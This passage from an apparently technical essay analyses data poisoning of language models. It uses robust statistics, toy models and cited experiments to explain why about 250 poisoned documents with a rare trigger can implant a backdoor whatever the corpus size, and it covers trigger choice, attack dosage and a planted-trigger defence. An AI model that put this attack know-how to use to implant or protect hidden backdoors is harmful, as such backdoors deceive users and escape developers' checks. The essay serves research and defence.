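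Halder and colleagues show that such exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In their simplified, exactly solvable model, q describes how fast extreme values become rare. If parameters and data grow in step, the exponent is q/(q+2). If the data become plentiful first, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33.

With any of these exponents, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm in a larger corpus. If ε falls 21.7-fold, the damage falls 470-fold when a is 2 and about sixfold when a is 0.6. A model's overall quality therefore depends on the poisoned share, although the gibberish backdoor did not.

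### Hiding in many dimensions

The √d in the table comes from estimating a mean in many dimensions. If each training example's gradient is a point in d-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, its squared distance from the mean is a sum of d terms that average σ² each. A typical clean point therefore lies about σ√d from the mean, which is 114,000σ for a model with 13 billion parameters. A poisoned point at that distance doesn't stand out by its distance. Clean points scatter in all directions and largely cancel out, but poisoned points can all lie in the same direction, in which case a poisoned fraction ε moves the average by εσ√d.

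Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, consider a case in which σ is 1 and all the outliers sit at one point, √d from the mean. They suppose that an oracle, unavailable in practice, identifies every point more than 2√d from the true mean, and that the statistician discards those points. The outliers are too close to the mean to be discarded, and the average of the remaining points is still off by about ε√d.

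For the smallest model, 250 poisoned documents make up 35 of every million tokens, which gives a shift of 0.86σ. For the largest, they make up 1.6 per million, which gives 0.18σ. The attacker gains from the extra dimensions but loses more from dilution, so the largest model needs 4.7 times as many poisoned documents for the same shift.

Real gradients may be much noisier in some directions than in others. Dalalyan and Minasyan show that the effective rank r, the total variance divided by the variance in the noisiest direction, then matters more than d. If r replaces d in the rule, the count grows as N/√r. If r is constant, the count grows 21.7-fold, as much as N does. The count would stay at 250 only if r grew 470-fold while the number of parameters grew 21.7-fold.

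Replacing the average with a median helps, but the error still grows with the dimension d. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. If a share ε of the data are outliers, each of these medians may be off by about ε (with σ = 1), and over d coordinates the errors combine to ε√d. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Each data point pulls on it with the same force, so distant outliers have no extra weight. However, the clean points lie so far away, in so many directions, that moving the estimate by a distance t creates a restoring pull of only about t/√d. Outliers that all pull one way therefore move it by about ε√d. Both medians have this error despite a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible.

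The Tukey median avoids this. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, its error is of order ε in any dimension d, but finding it is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that always works is not expected. They also describe a procedure that reaches the same accuracy by checking a grid of directions, but its running time grows as 2^d.

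Huber complained in 1997 that existing high-breakdown methods could not handle even a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) recall in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. Two groups solved the problem independently in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension d. One of these algorithms repeatedly filters out points that stand out along a suspicious direction. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, reached an error that grows only as √log d. At 13 billion dimensions that factor is about 4.8, compared with 114,000 for √d. Lai, Rao and Vempala's program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, which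 is far fewer than 13 billion dimensions.

### The smallest possible error

No algorithm can reduce the error below the order of ε, however much data it has. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this by constructing two scenarios that cannot be distinguished from the data.

An adversary who controls a fraction ε = 1% of the data can make two normal distributions indistinguishable if both have standard deviation 1 and their means are 0 and 0.0253. When the honest values come from the first distribution, the adversary adds false points only where the second curve is higher. When they come from the second, the adversary adds points only where the first is higher. In both cases, the density of the combined data is the higher of the two curves at every point, multiplied by 0.99. Any estimator must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.0127, half the distance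 between the means. The median's worst-case shift at 1% contamination is also 0.0127. In d dimensions the adversary can do the same along a single direction, so the same lower bound on the error applies.

The limit is higher if we know less about the honest data. If we know only that its variance is at most of order σ², it could include a small share ε of points at a distance of σ/√ε. Those points add ε · σ²/ε = σ² to the variance, which is allowed, and move the mean by ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. An adversary who can delete data removes these points, and nobody can tell whether they existed. When the tails are thinner, such points can move the mean less. Diakonikolas and Kane give the limit as ε√log(1/ε) for tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and Lai and colleagues give ε^(3/4) for data with bounded fourth moments.

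The table applies these rates to 250 poisoned documents, with tokens as the sample points. The theorems leave out constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Estimator and assumption about honest data | Error, in units of σ | 600 million parameters, millionths of σ | 13 billion parameters, millionths of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, normal distribution | ε | 35 | 1.6 |
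| Best possible, tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε) | 110 | 5.9 |
| Best possible, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 450 | 45 |
| Best possible, bounded variance only | √ε | 5,900 | 1,300 |
| Plain average after removing obvious outliers | ε√d | 860,000 | 180,000 |

Bounded variance is the safest assumption for gradients. Under it, the poison in the 13-billion-parameter run could move a plain average by about 0.18σ and the best robust estimate by on the order of 0.0013σ, about 145 times less. The four best-possible rates depend on the corpus only through the poisoned fraction ε, so with a robust estimator the poison count needed for a given shift would grow in proportion to N, as it does under bounded influence.

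These figures leave out the error that comes from having limited data. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, prove a bound of order

σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) + σ√(d/n)

for n samples, and note that the second term is unavoidable even without any corruption. At 20 tokens per parameter it is 0.22σ, more than the poison contributes to the plain average and far more than 0.0013σ. The 2018 paper's theorem for bounded variance has no second term, but it requires about (d/ε) log d samples, enough to bring the sampling error down to the size of √ε. For the 13-billion-parameter run that would be some 700,000 times as many tokens as it used. Chen and colleagues need only about d log d, which comes to 300 billion and is close to the 260 billion in the run.

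The poison can matter even when it adds less to the total error than sampling does. Sampling error is spread over 13 billion directions and is only about 0.000002σ along any one direction chosen in advance. The poison's entire 0.18σ shift is in a single direction that the attacker chooses. But Chen and colleagues' bound covers the total error, so it does not guarantee that a robust estimate would limit the shift in that direction to 0.0013σ.

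### What counts as one sample?

The theorems apply to a sample of separate, independent points, but text does not come divided that way, so the poisoned share depends on the unit counted. In the largest run, 1.6 tokens per million were poisoned. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them, and the poisoned share of documents was also 1.6 per million. If the clean documents were half as long as the poisoned ones, the share of documents was 0.8 per million.

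The choice of unit also changes σ, and therefore which points look like outliers. If tokens were independent, averaging over the 1,680 tokens in a document would reduce the noise by a factor of about 41. Suppose every token in a poisoned document pushes the parameters in the same direction, and none pushes harder than an ordinary token. No single token would stand out, but the document's average gradient could be 41 times as long as a clean document's, and a rule for removing obvious outliers would remove it. The real factor is smaller because tokens are not independent, since each is part of the context for those that follow.

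We could also count sources instead of documents. If a single attacker writes all 250 documents, every run has one bad source, and one is enough at every model size. That matches the prediction for unbounded influence, as we would expect, since nothing limits how many documents one source can contribute.

Another possible unit is the training step. In the Pythia runs, poison worked less efficiently when many examples shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they did not test this directly. In a theorem stated in terms of ε, a hundred poisoned examples count the same whether they fall in one batch or in a hundred. In the main pretraining runs, the poisoned documents were so sparse that few would have shared a batch. The number of documents was therefore nearly equal to the number of poisoned steps, and those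 runs cannot show which matters.

### Breakdown when the output has limits

Breakdown usually means that an estimate can be driven to infinity, which cannot happen to a language model's probabilities. Statisticians had already faced a similar difficulty in nonlinear regression. Stromberg and Ruppert imagine two investigators who fit the same model to the same data by least squares and get identical curves. The breakdown point is 1 for the investigator who estimates an angle, which must lie between −90 and 90 degrees, but 1/n for the one who estimates the tangent of that angle, which can take any value.

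Stromberg and Ruppert therefore defined breakdown in terms of the fitted function h(x, θ) instead of its parameters. An estimator breaks down at an input x if bad data can push the prediction there as far from its original value as any choice of parameters could. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that does this at some x, excluding inputs where the prediction can never change. A single triggered input is enough, so a backdoor can count as breakdown even if the model behaves normally on every other input. But the bad data would have to be able to push the probability of the implanted behaviour arbitrarily close to its maximum.

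Limits on the data can even reverse the ranking of estimators. Stromberg and Ruppert fitted a logistic curve, which always lies between 0 and 1, to 13 points. An attacker who may record any value can break least squares by changing one point. If the false values must also lie between 0 and 1, the attacker has to change 12. The least median of squares, which minimises the median squared error, can withstand bad values in nearly half the data in linear regression, but in this example four changes within the allowed range break it. Someone poisoning a language model is similarly restricted, because every false observation has to be text. A high classical breakdown point is therefore weak evidence that a training method would resist poisoned text.

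A neural network's parameters are a particularly poor guide to its robustness. Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, studied the trimmed loss, which sums only the h smallest of n squared errors. In linear regression it raises the breakdown point from 1/n to (n−h+1)/n, or just over 10% at their setting of h = 0.9n. They show that a similar guarantee extends to the parameters of nonlinear models with suitable regularisation. Yet in their experiments, networks trained with robust losses still fitted the outliers. The parameters stayed finite, as the theorem required, but a flexible network can fit the clean points and the outliers together, and an outlier that it fits well no longer has a large error to trim. Okuno and Yagishita therefore added a penalty on how sharply the fitted function varies, and proved that the trimmed loss then keeps the function's variation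 finite for up to n − h outliers.

How long training lasts matters too. *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (2022) defines breakdown by the largest parameters that a network reaches at any point in training. It does not allow early stopping, because any network could then be called robust by stopping right after initialisation. Pretraining always ends after a finite number of steps, so if developers also limit the size of each step, the parameters stay finite whatever the corpus contains. None of the models that produced gibberish on command had broken down under a definition based on parameters.

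Other definitions replace infinity with a failure that suits the task. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes one for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Breakdown occurs when bad data can turn that boundary by at least 90 degrees, which leaves a good classifier with little ability to tell the classes apart. This definition suits an attack on the whole classifier, but not a backdoor, which leaves most of a model's decisions unchanged. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines a breakdown number that depends on the level of risk, or expected error, the estimator must achieve. This could describe a backdoor if we measured risk only on inputs that contain the trigger, since a backdoor with a rare trigger would barely change the risk over all inputs.

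In *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations*, Genton and Lucas (2003) define breakdown, roughly, as the point at which the honest data no longer affect an estimator's answer. They do not specify in advance which answers count as failures. Their definition also covers observations that depend on one another, as the tokens of a document do. It comes closest to describing the gibberish experiment, where 250 documents still implanted the backdoor when the clean corpus was halved or doubled.

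## Why does a rare trigger escape dilution by clean data?

The contamination fraction ε counts every document in the corpus, but most documents have little bearing on what a model does after a trigger. A recipe that doesn't contain the trigger shows how recipes continue without it. Suppose that m poisoned documents and c clean ones contain the trigger. The poisoned share of these documents is the local contamination,

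m/(m + c),

which does not depend on the corpus size N.

The training loss explains why this share matters. Let p be the probability of gibberish that a model assigns after the trigger, and suppose the model can adjust p without changing anything else it does. The part of the loss that depends on p is then

−m log p − c log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = m/(m + c). Documents without the trigger add terms that do not contain p, so a million more of them leave the best value of p where it was.

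If no clean document contains the trigger, c is 0 and the local contamination is 1. The highest breakdown point of any shift-equivariant estimator is 1/2, so none of them can withstand this. Even a median over the triggered documents would be computed entirely from false readings.

If the trigger is instead a common phrase that occurs in a share f of clean documents, c is about fN and the local contamination is m/(m + fN), or ε/(ε + f), so the poisoned fraction ε matters again. The table shows the local contamination from 250 poisoned documents in corpora the size of those used for the smallest and largest gibberish models, assuming clean and poisoned documents are equally long.

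| Clean documents containing the trigger | 7.1 million documents | 155 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4% | 0.16% |

If the trigger phrase appears in one document in 10,000, an attacker who wants half of the documents containing it to be poisoned would need about 710 poisoned documents in the smaller corpus and 15,500 in the larger. Someone trying to implant a false belief about a well-known subject faces the same difficulty, because many clean documents discuss that subject.

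### A model with one weight

A toy model makes the argument easier to follow. It is only an illustration, since a language model has billions of weights and uses each of them for many inputs. The toy model has a single weight w and outputs wx, where x is 1 if a document contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The correct output is 1 for poisoned documents and 0 for clean ones. Least squares with a penalty λ on large weights minimises

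m(1 − w)² + cw² + λw².

Clean documents without the trigger have x = 0, so their error is zero whatever w is. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = m/(m + c + λ).

The penalty has the same effect as λ extra clean documents that contain the trigger. If λ is 100 and c is 0, 250 poisoned documents give w = 0.71 in a corpus of any size.

Dilution returns if the penalty grows with the corpus. Suppose the developer minimises the average loss per document plus a fixed penalty κw². Multiplying by N gives λ = κN, so w falls as the corpus grows. With κ at one millionth, w is 0.97 in the smaller corpus and 0.62 in the larger, the same values as for a trigger that occurs in one clean document in a million. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, could have this effect because a larger corpus usually means more steps. The gibberish backdoor did not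 weaken in larger corpora, so any such effect must have been small over the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

Training by gradient descent gives a similar result. If c is 0, there is no penalty, and the loss on a poisoned document is ½(1 − w)², each poisoned step adds η(1 − w) to the weight, where η is the learning rate. The gap between w and 1 therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − η each time. Starting from zero, m poisoned steps give

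w = 1 − (1 − η)^m.

At η = 0.01, the weight is 0.63 after 100 poisoned steps, 0.92 after 250 and 0.99 after 500. Steps on clean documents have zero gradient, so the number of them between poisoned documents makes no difference. The value of η is arbitrary, so the toy model explains why the result doesn't depend on N, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed should be near 250.

Even with one weight, the effect of poisoning depends on the trigger's strength in training as well as the number of poisoned documents. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, where an attacker can make the trigger stronger in training than in use. A stronger trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to fit, which may reduce their influence. The toy model has the same trade-off. If the trigger has strength α in training and 1 in use, and c is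 0, then w = mα/(mα² + λ). With m and λ both 250, the weight is 0.5 at α = 1 but only 0.4 at α = 2, because a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisoned documents.

### Room for a second rule

The toy model has a weight that only the trigger uses. Whether a realistic model has an equivalent depends on how much freedom it has left after fitting the clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined this freedom precisely for two-class problems.

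In this setting, some rule available to the learner classifies all ordinary inputs correctly, and the learner picks a rule that makes as few errors as possible on the training data. The attacker takes inputs from one class, adds a trigger that does not change their true class, and labels them as the other class. The memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of unusual inputs that the available rules can label in all 2^k possible ways while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly with probability 1.

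Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, a backdoor attack exists. It needs a number of poisoned examples of order

(V + log(1/δ))/r,

where r is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will accept failure, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their criteria. They observed in 2021, four years before the gibberish experiment, that a vanishingly small fraction of poisoned examples could be enough if the quantity was large enough.

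Suppose a linear classifier uses a plane to separate two classes of honest data points that all lie on a table top. Tilting the plane about the line where it meets the table changes how it classifies some points above the table, but no honest point changes class. An attacker can therefore use height as the trigger. In general, if the honest data occupy s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will probably work as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to know which dimensions the data use.

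Now suppose the honest data fill a solid convex region and the boundary between the classes must pass through a fixed point inside it. Turning the boundary by any amount misclassifies the ordinary inputs in a wedge of the region. The capacity is zero, so this problem allows no backdoor.

However, filling the space does not always give enough protection. Manoj and Blum also consider numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the true class changes s times along the line and the learner's rule can change up to d times. Each stored exception uses two changes, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

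Language models plausibly have both kinds of freedom, since some strings never occur in clean text and the models are flexible enough to memorise exceptions. But the theorem does not explain why so few documents were needed. For linear classifiers, V is about the number of dimensions. If V similarly grew with the number of parameters in language models, the theorem's sufficient number would be in the billions, and it would rise about 21.7-fold between the smallest and largest gibberish models. The theorem also assumes that some rule fits all the training data perfectly, but ordinary text can continue in many ways, so no model predicts every token with certainty.

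### Flat directions in the loss

The smooth theory's formula for the shift in the parameters, −εH⁻¹g, seemed to predict that a fixed number of documents would matter less in a larger corpus. In the toy model, if we take half the squared error as the loss, the average clean loss is about (c/2N)w². Its curvature H is c/N, and the poison's gradient g at w = 0 is −1. The predicted shift is therefore

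(m/N)/(c/N) = m/c.

A larger corpus reduces the poisoned fraction, but if c stays fixed, it also reduces the curvature in the same proportion, so N cancels. The result is close to the exact answer, m/(m + c), when m is much smaller than c. If the trigger is a common phrase, the curvature stays at f as the corpus grows, so the shift, ε/f, shrinks.

When c = 0, the curvature is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The theory requires upward curvature, and that requirement fails in the one direction that the clean data never use. The parameter can then move all the way to w = 1, however small ε is.

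The smooth theory also shows why the clean loss is a poor way to detect poisoning. When the theory's conditions hold, the clean loss rises only in proportion to ε², which is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² for 250 documents in the largest gibberish run. In the flat direction of the toy model, the clean loss does not rise at all.

Backdoored models have behaved much like clean ones in ordinary tests. Souly and colleagues found that the original Pythia model and a backdoored version scored within one percentage point of each other on each of eight standard benchmarks of language and reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned agents matched the abilities of a clean model at each stage of training. After post-training, none of the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks.

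Real models seem to have many nearly flat directions. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss for a model with 168 million parameters, after adjusting for how its optimiser scales each parameter's steps. For x near zero, the share of directions with curvature below x was roughly proportional to x^0.33, so lowering x a thousandfold reduces the number of such directions only about tenfold. The estimate does not identify which of these directions a trigger would use.

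Their solvable model also has a version of local contamination. Each training example carries information about only one of many coordinates, so the effect of a poisoned example depends on how many clean examples share its coordinate. If each coordinate has about 20 clean examples, one poisoned example makes up about 5% of the evidence about it, whether the model has a million coordinates or a billion. If the data grow much faster than the number of coordinates, clean examples outweigh the poison everywhere. The poison in this model lands on coordinates at random, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor can aim every poisoned document at the same trigger.

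Halder and colleagues measured exponents in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These exponents describe the loss of quality on clean text at much higher doses of poison. Every poisoned example contained a trigger followed by gibberish or a French translation, but at these doses perplexity also rose on clean text, which lacked the trigger.

The measured exponent was near 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in smaller models and rose above 1 in larger ones, whereas the smooth theory requires 2. One reason for an exponent of 1 is that a trained model is not exactly at the minimum of the loss on new text, so the loss still has a slope there and a small shift has a proportionate effect. Halder and colleagues warn that the pattern may not continue to very small ε, so we cannot use their exponents to estimate how much 250 documents would harm a model's general quality.

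### Clean examples without the trigger

In the toy model, clean examples without the trigger have no effect on the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that these examples can strengthen it.

The paper's main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that do not visibly contain it. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael, and on none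 of the others. Training for equally long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps were not the cause.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a model that has two weights, one for the trigger (a name) and one for the task (continuing a list of numbers). In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always occur together, so either weight could account for the German output. The task is a much more prominent feature than the name, so fitting the data through the task weight incurs a smaller penalty, and the model relies mostly on that weight. The test questions do not involve number lists, so the task weight has no effect on them. Adding clean lists, in which the task occurs without the trigger or German output, makes the model rely on the trigger weight instead.

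If λ₁ is the penalty on the task weight, λ₂ the penalty on the trigger weight, n the number of clean examples, and q their similarity to the poisoned task on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected strength of the backdoor is

1/(1 + λ₂/m + λ₂/(λ₁ + qn)).

Clarke and colleagues use λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the strength is 0.03. If q = 1, it is 0.69 with 10,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. As n grows, the strength rises towards a limit of m/(m + λ₂), about 0.77, which is the one-weight formula with c = 0. The one-weight model therefore describes the case where clean data have already ruled out every explanation except the trigger.

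Pretraining may be close to that case. The gibberish documents began with ordinary text, but the rest of the corpus contained vast amounts of ordinary text that did not lead to gibberish. On this account, doubling the clean corpus would change little because the model already had ample evidence that the trigger led to the gibberish. This is an extrapolation from fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, who did not test pretraining.

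An experiment with an image classifier shows more directly that clean data affect how far a backdoor spreads to inputs the poison didn't cover. A small network was fine-tuned on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, all with a white patch in one corner and labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. Local contamination was 1 for patched digits from 0 to 4, and the network almost always read new ones as 7s, with or without further clean data. The patch had this effect on only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this figure to 60.5%, while adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

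Removing the trigger stops the behaviour, as local contamination predicts. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from the number-list prompts, so that poisoned and clean prompts looked alike, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine set-ups. Some of these had exceeded 90% with the names included. They also cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) on subliminal learning, in which using a teacher without the trait for 25% of the data almost stopped the trait from passing on. If nothing distinguished the two teachers' prompts, the local contamination was still 75%, so the trait disappeared much faster than m/(m + c) would suggest.

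Other results show that clean data without the trigger can weaken a backdoor. In the number-list experiments, extra clean data began to lower the success rate once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. The two-weight formula does not predict this. Sparse poison alone cannot explain it either, because poison was also very sparse in the gibberish pretraining runs and extra clean data did not weaken the backdoor there.

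Souly and colleagues found another exception when they placed all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning. The attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless, trigger-free requests than after 1,000, and they had no good explanation. When they continued to train a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, its backdoor weakened roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the one-weight model without a penalty, it would not have weakened at all. Real models use the same weights for triggered and ordinary text, so training on one can change how the model responds to the other.

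### Clean examples with the trigger

The most direct test would keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. With 250 of each, the one-weight model predicts a weight of at most one half, whatever the size of the corpus. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot write those clean documents, but can plant other triggers and train the language model to ignore them.

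Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested this defence in fine-tuning. The attacker poisoned 20% of 52,000 instructions and answers so that a trigger made the model reply rudely. The defender added four rare letter pairs, each followed by a nonsense answer, to another 4% of the data. After training the model on this mixture, Kim and Lee inserted each of the four letter pairs into 128 clean examples and trained the model to prefer the clean answers to the nonsense. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama2-7B, an older open model from Meta, on instructions containing the attacker's trigger.

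| Attacker's trigger | After poisoning | After fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | After the planted-trigger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| The writing style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

For three of the four triggers, fine-tuning on the same clean examples without any planted triggers barely weakened the backdoor, as we would expect if those examples had little bearing on the attacker's trigger. The exception was the style of instructions that the attacker had rewritten with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ordinary instructions may resemble that style closely enough to act as clean examples of the trigger. This explanation is tentative, because the same fine-tuning lowered the style trigger's success rate only from 87.0% to 50.5% when the implanted behaviour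 was refusing to answer.

The planted triggers were different from the attacker's, so the defence depended on the model treating them alike. Kim and Lee designed the mixture to encourage the model to form a single internal representation of all the triggers. Their results are therefore evidence that clean answers to triggered inputs can remove a backdoor, but they do not measure the effect of c for the attacker's own trigger.

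They also show that the order of training matters. The attacker poisoned about 10,400 examples, and the defender corrected the model with at most 512 clean examples that had triggers added. Even if these all counted as clean examples of the attacker's trigger, the local contamination would be 95%. But the formula m/(m + c) assumes that poisoned and clean examples are mixed, and here the corrections came last. In the one-weight model with η = 0.01, each correction multiplies the weight by 0.99. The weight cannot exceed 1 however much poison came before, so 250 later corrections leave it at most about 0.08.

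Local contamination does not explain why some triggers work better than others. A file path containing a company's name is at least as likely to occur in clean text as a rare string of characters, so judging by local contamination alone, the rare string should work at least as well. Yet in the largest agents that Hu and colleagues trained, the file path worked far better at the same dose.

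## Why hundreds of documents, and not one or a million?

When no clean document contains the trigger, the local contamination is 100% whether an attacker plants one document or 250. Yet 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the gibberish backdoor at any model size, while 250 succeeded at every size. The lack of contradicting text explains why a larger clean corpus does not raise the number of poisoned documents needed, but something else must determine that number.

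### When one example is enough

For some models, one example really is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a list of weights f and answers 1 if the score f·x is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

½|f|² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x),

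where y is an example's label and C sets how much fitting the examples matters compared with keeping the weights small. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example that has length r in that direction and the label 1. The attack works with high probability if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of training examples and R is the maximum length a clean example can have. The overlap τ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between the poisoned example and any clean one, so τ = 0 means the poisoned example is perpendicular to every clean one.

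The formula follows because the trained weights are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a factor of at most C. If the poisoned example's score is below 1, its factor is C, and it adds Cr² to its own score. The clean examples can lower this score by at most CnτRr. The score must therefore reach 1 if Cr² − CnτRr > 1, and solving for r gives the condition above. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poisoned example to an input, where B is the largest absolute score a clean input can have. This raises the input's score by at least B, so the resulting score cannot be negative.

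Suppose R and C are both 1 and τ is 0.01. With 1,000 training examples, the poisoned example must be about 10 times as long as the longest clean one, and with 100,000 it must be 1,000 times as long. But if τ is zero, the required length doesn't depend directly on n, and r need only exceed 1/√C, which is 1 here. This case is the many-dimensional version of the one-weight model, where only the trigger used the weight. The same exception applies if the developer minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, because C then shrinks as 1/n and the required length grows as √n.

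The same derivation works for m identical poisoned examples, and the condition becomes

m > nτR/r + 1/(Cr²).

The first term is proportional to the size of the training set, and the second is fixed. For a random direction in d dimensions, τ is of order 1/√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the first term grows roughly as n/√d. That is the rate for outliers hidden in noise, which the gibberish experiments ruled out. If the trigger uses a direction that clean data leave empty, only the second term remains. Fewer examples can then have the same effect if they are stronger, because m and r appear only as mr², so one example that is 15.8 times as long has the same effect as 250.

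Someone who poisons text cannot make that exchange. The model represents each token by a fixed vector, so the attacker cannot include a word whose vector is 15.8 times as long as the others. The bounded slope of the loss and the usual cap on gradients also limit how much one example can change the model. The attacker therefore has to supply more examples.

Peinemann and colleagues extend their theorem to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof requires wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It also requires a network with no constant terms, so that doubling the input doubles the output. A poisoned example that is scaled up enough then outweighs any clean input. Text has no equivalent of doubling an input. In their experiments on images, spam and other data, the attack reached 100% success with examples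 scaled up far less than the theorem requires. They did not study whether a filter would notice such an unusual example.

### How far one document can move a prediction

A second toy model shows why limited strength might lead to hundreds of documents. Let p be the probability of the implanted behaviour after the trigger, and let z be its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The loss on a poisoned document is −ln p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1−p). Each poisoned step therefore raises z by η(1−p), which is never more than η. If we treat the steps as continuous, m of them take the log-odds from z₀ to z, where

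ηm = (z + e^z) − (z₀ + e^z₀).

The table gives the approximate number of poisoned documents needed when η is 0.1. I chose this η to make one entry equal 250, so that entry is not a prediction of the model.

| Probability before poisoning | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 48 | 79 | 181 |
| 1 in a million | 117 | 148 | 250 |
| 1 in a trillion | 255 | 286 | 388 |

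Each document can raise the log-odds of the behaviour by at most 0.1, so one is not enough. The increase needed grows only logarithmically with how unlikely the behaviour was at the start. Making the behaviour a million times less likely at the start adds only 138 documents, so a million are unnecessary.

In a real model, η stands for the learning rate multiplied by how strongly the weights respond to the triggered text. In a linear classifier, that response is the example's squared length, r², so one long example can have as much effect as many shorter ones. No theory discussed here predicts η for a language model, or explains why it should be similar at 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

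The table also has something like a threshold. For a behaviour that starts at one in a million, the first 117 documents raise the probability to only 10%, and the next 31 raise it to 50%. Clarke and colleagues found a similarly steep rise in an experiment with Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it to answer requests from a user called Michael with bird names that had gone out of use since 1838, and requests from other users with current names. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, the rate was 7.7%. The one-weight formula m/(m + λ), fitted to the first result, predicts 36% for the second. The real drop was much larger, as we would expect if a score has to build up before the behaviour appears.

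### Does feature learning explain the constant?

Real networks also change how they represent their inputs during training, which the toy models leave out. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solved a small model that includes this. Its clean data form two normally distributed classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction v, and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is a single neuron,

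f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

in which the squared term responds to one direction u, its feature. If u is fixed and perpendicular to the trigger (after rescaling the data so that the noise is equal in all directions), training sets β to zero and the neuron is a linear classifier. If u lines up with the trigger, the squared term becomes a trigger detector. Seddik and Seddik assume perfect alignment. When they trained every part of the neuron by gradient descent, the overlap reached 0.6 to 0.95 of its maximum.

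For small π, the attack success rate depends on πα²T² with fixed features and on πα⁴T⁴ with learned ones, where T measures the trigger's size relative to the spread of the clean data. In the linear case, the poison tilts the weights in proportion to πα, and the trigger then moves an input by α in that direction, so the effect grows as πα². The squared term's coefficient β grows as πα², and its response to a triggered input grows as α², so its effect grows as πα⁴.

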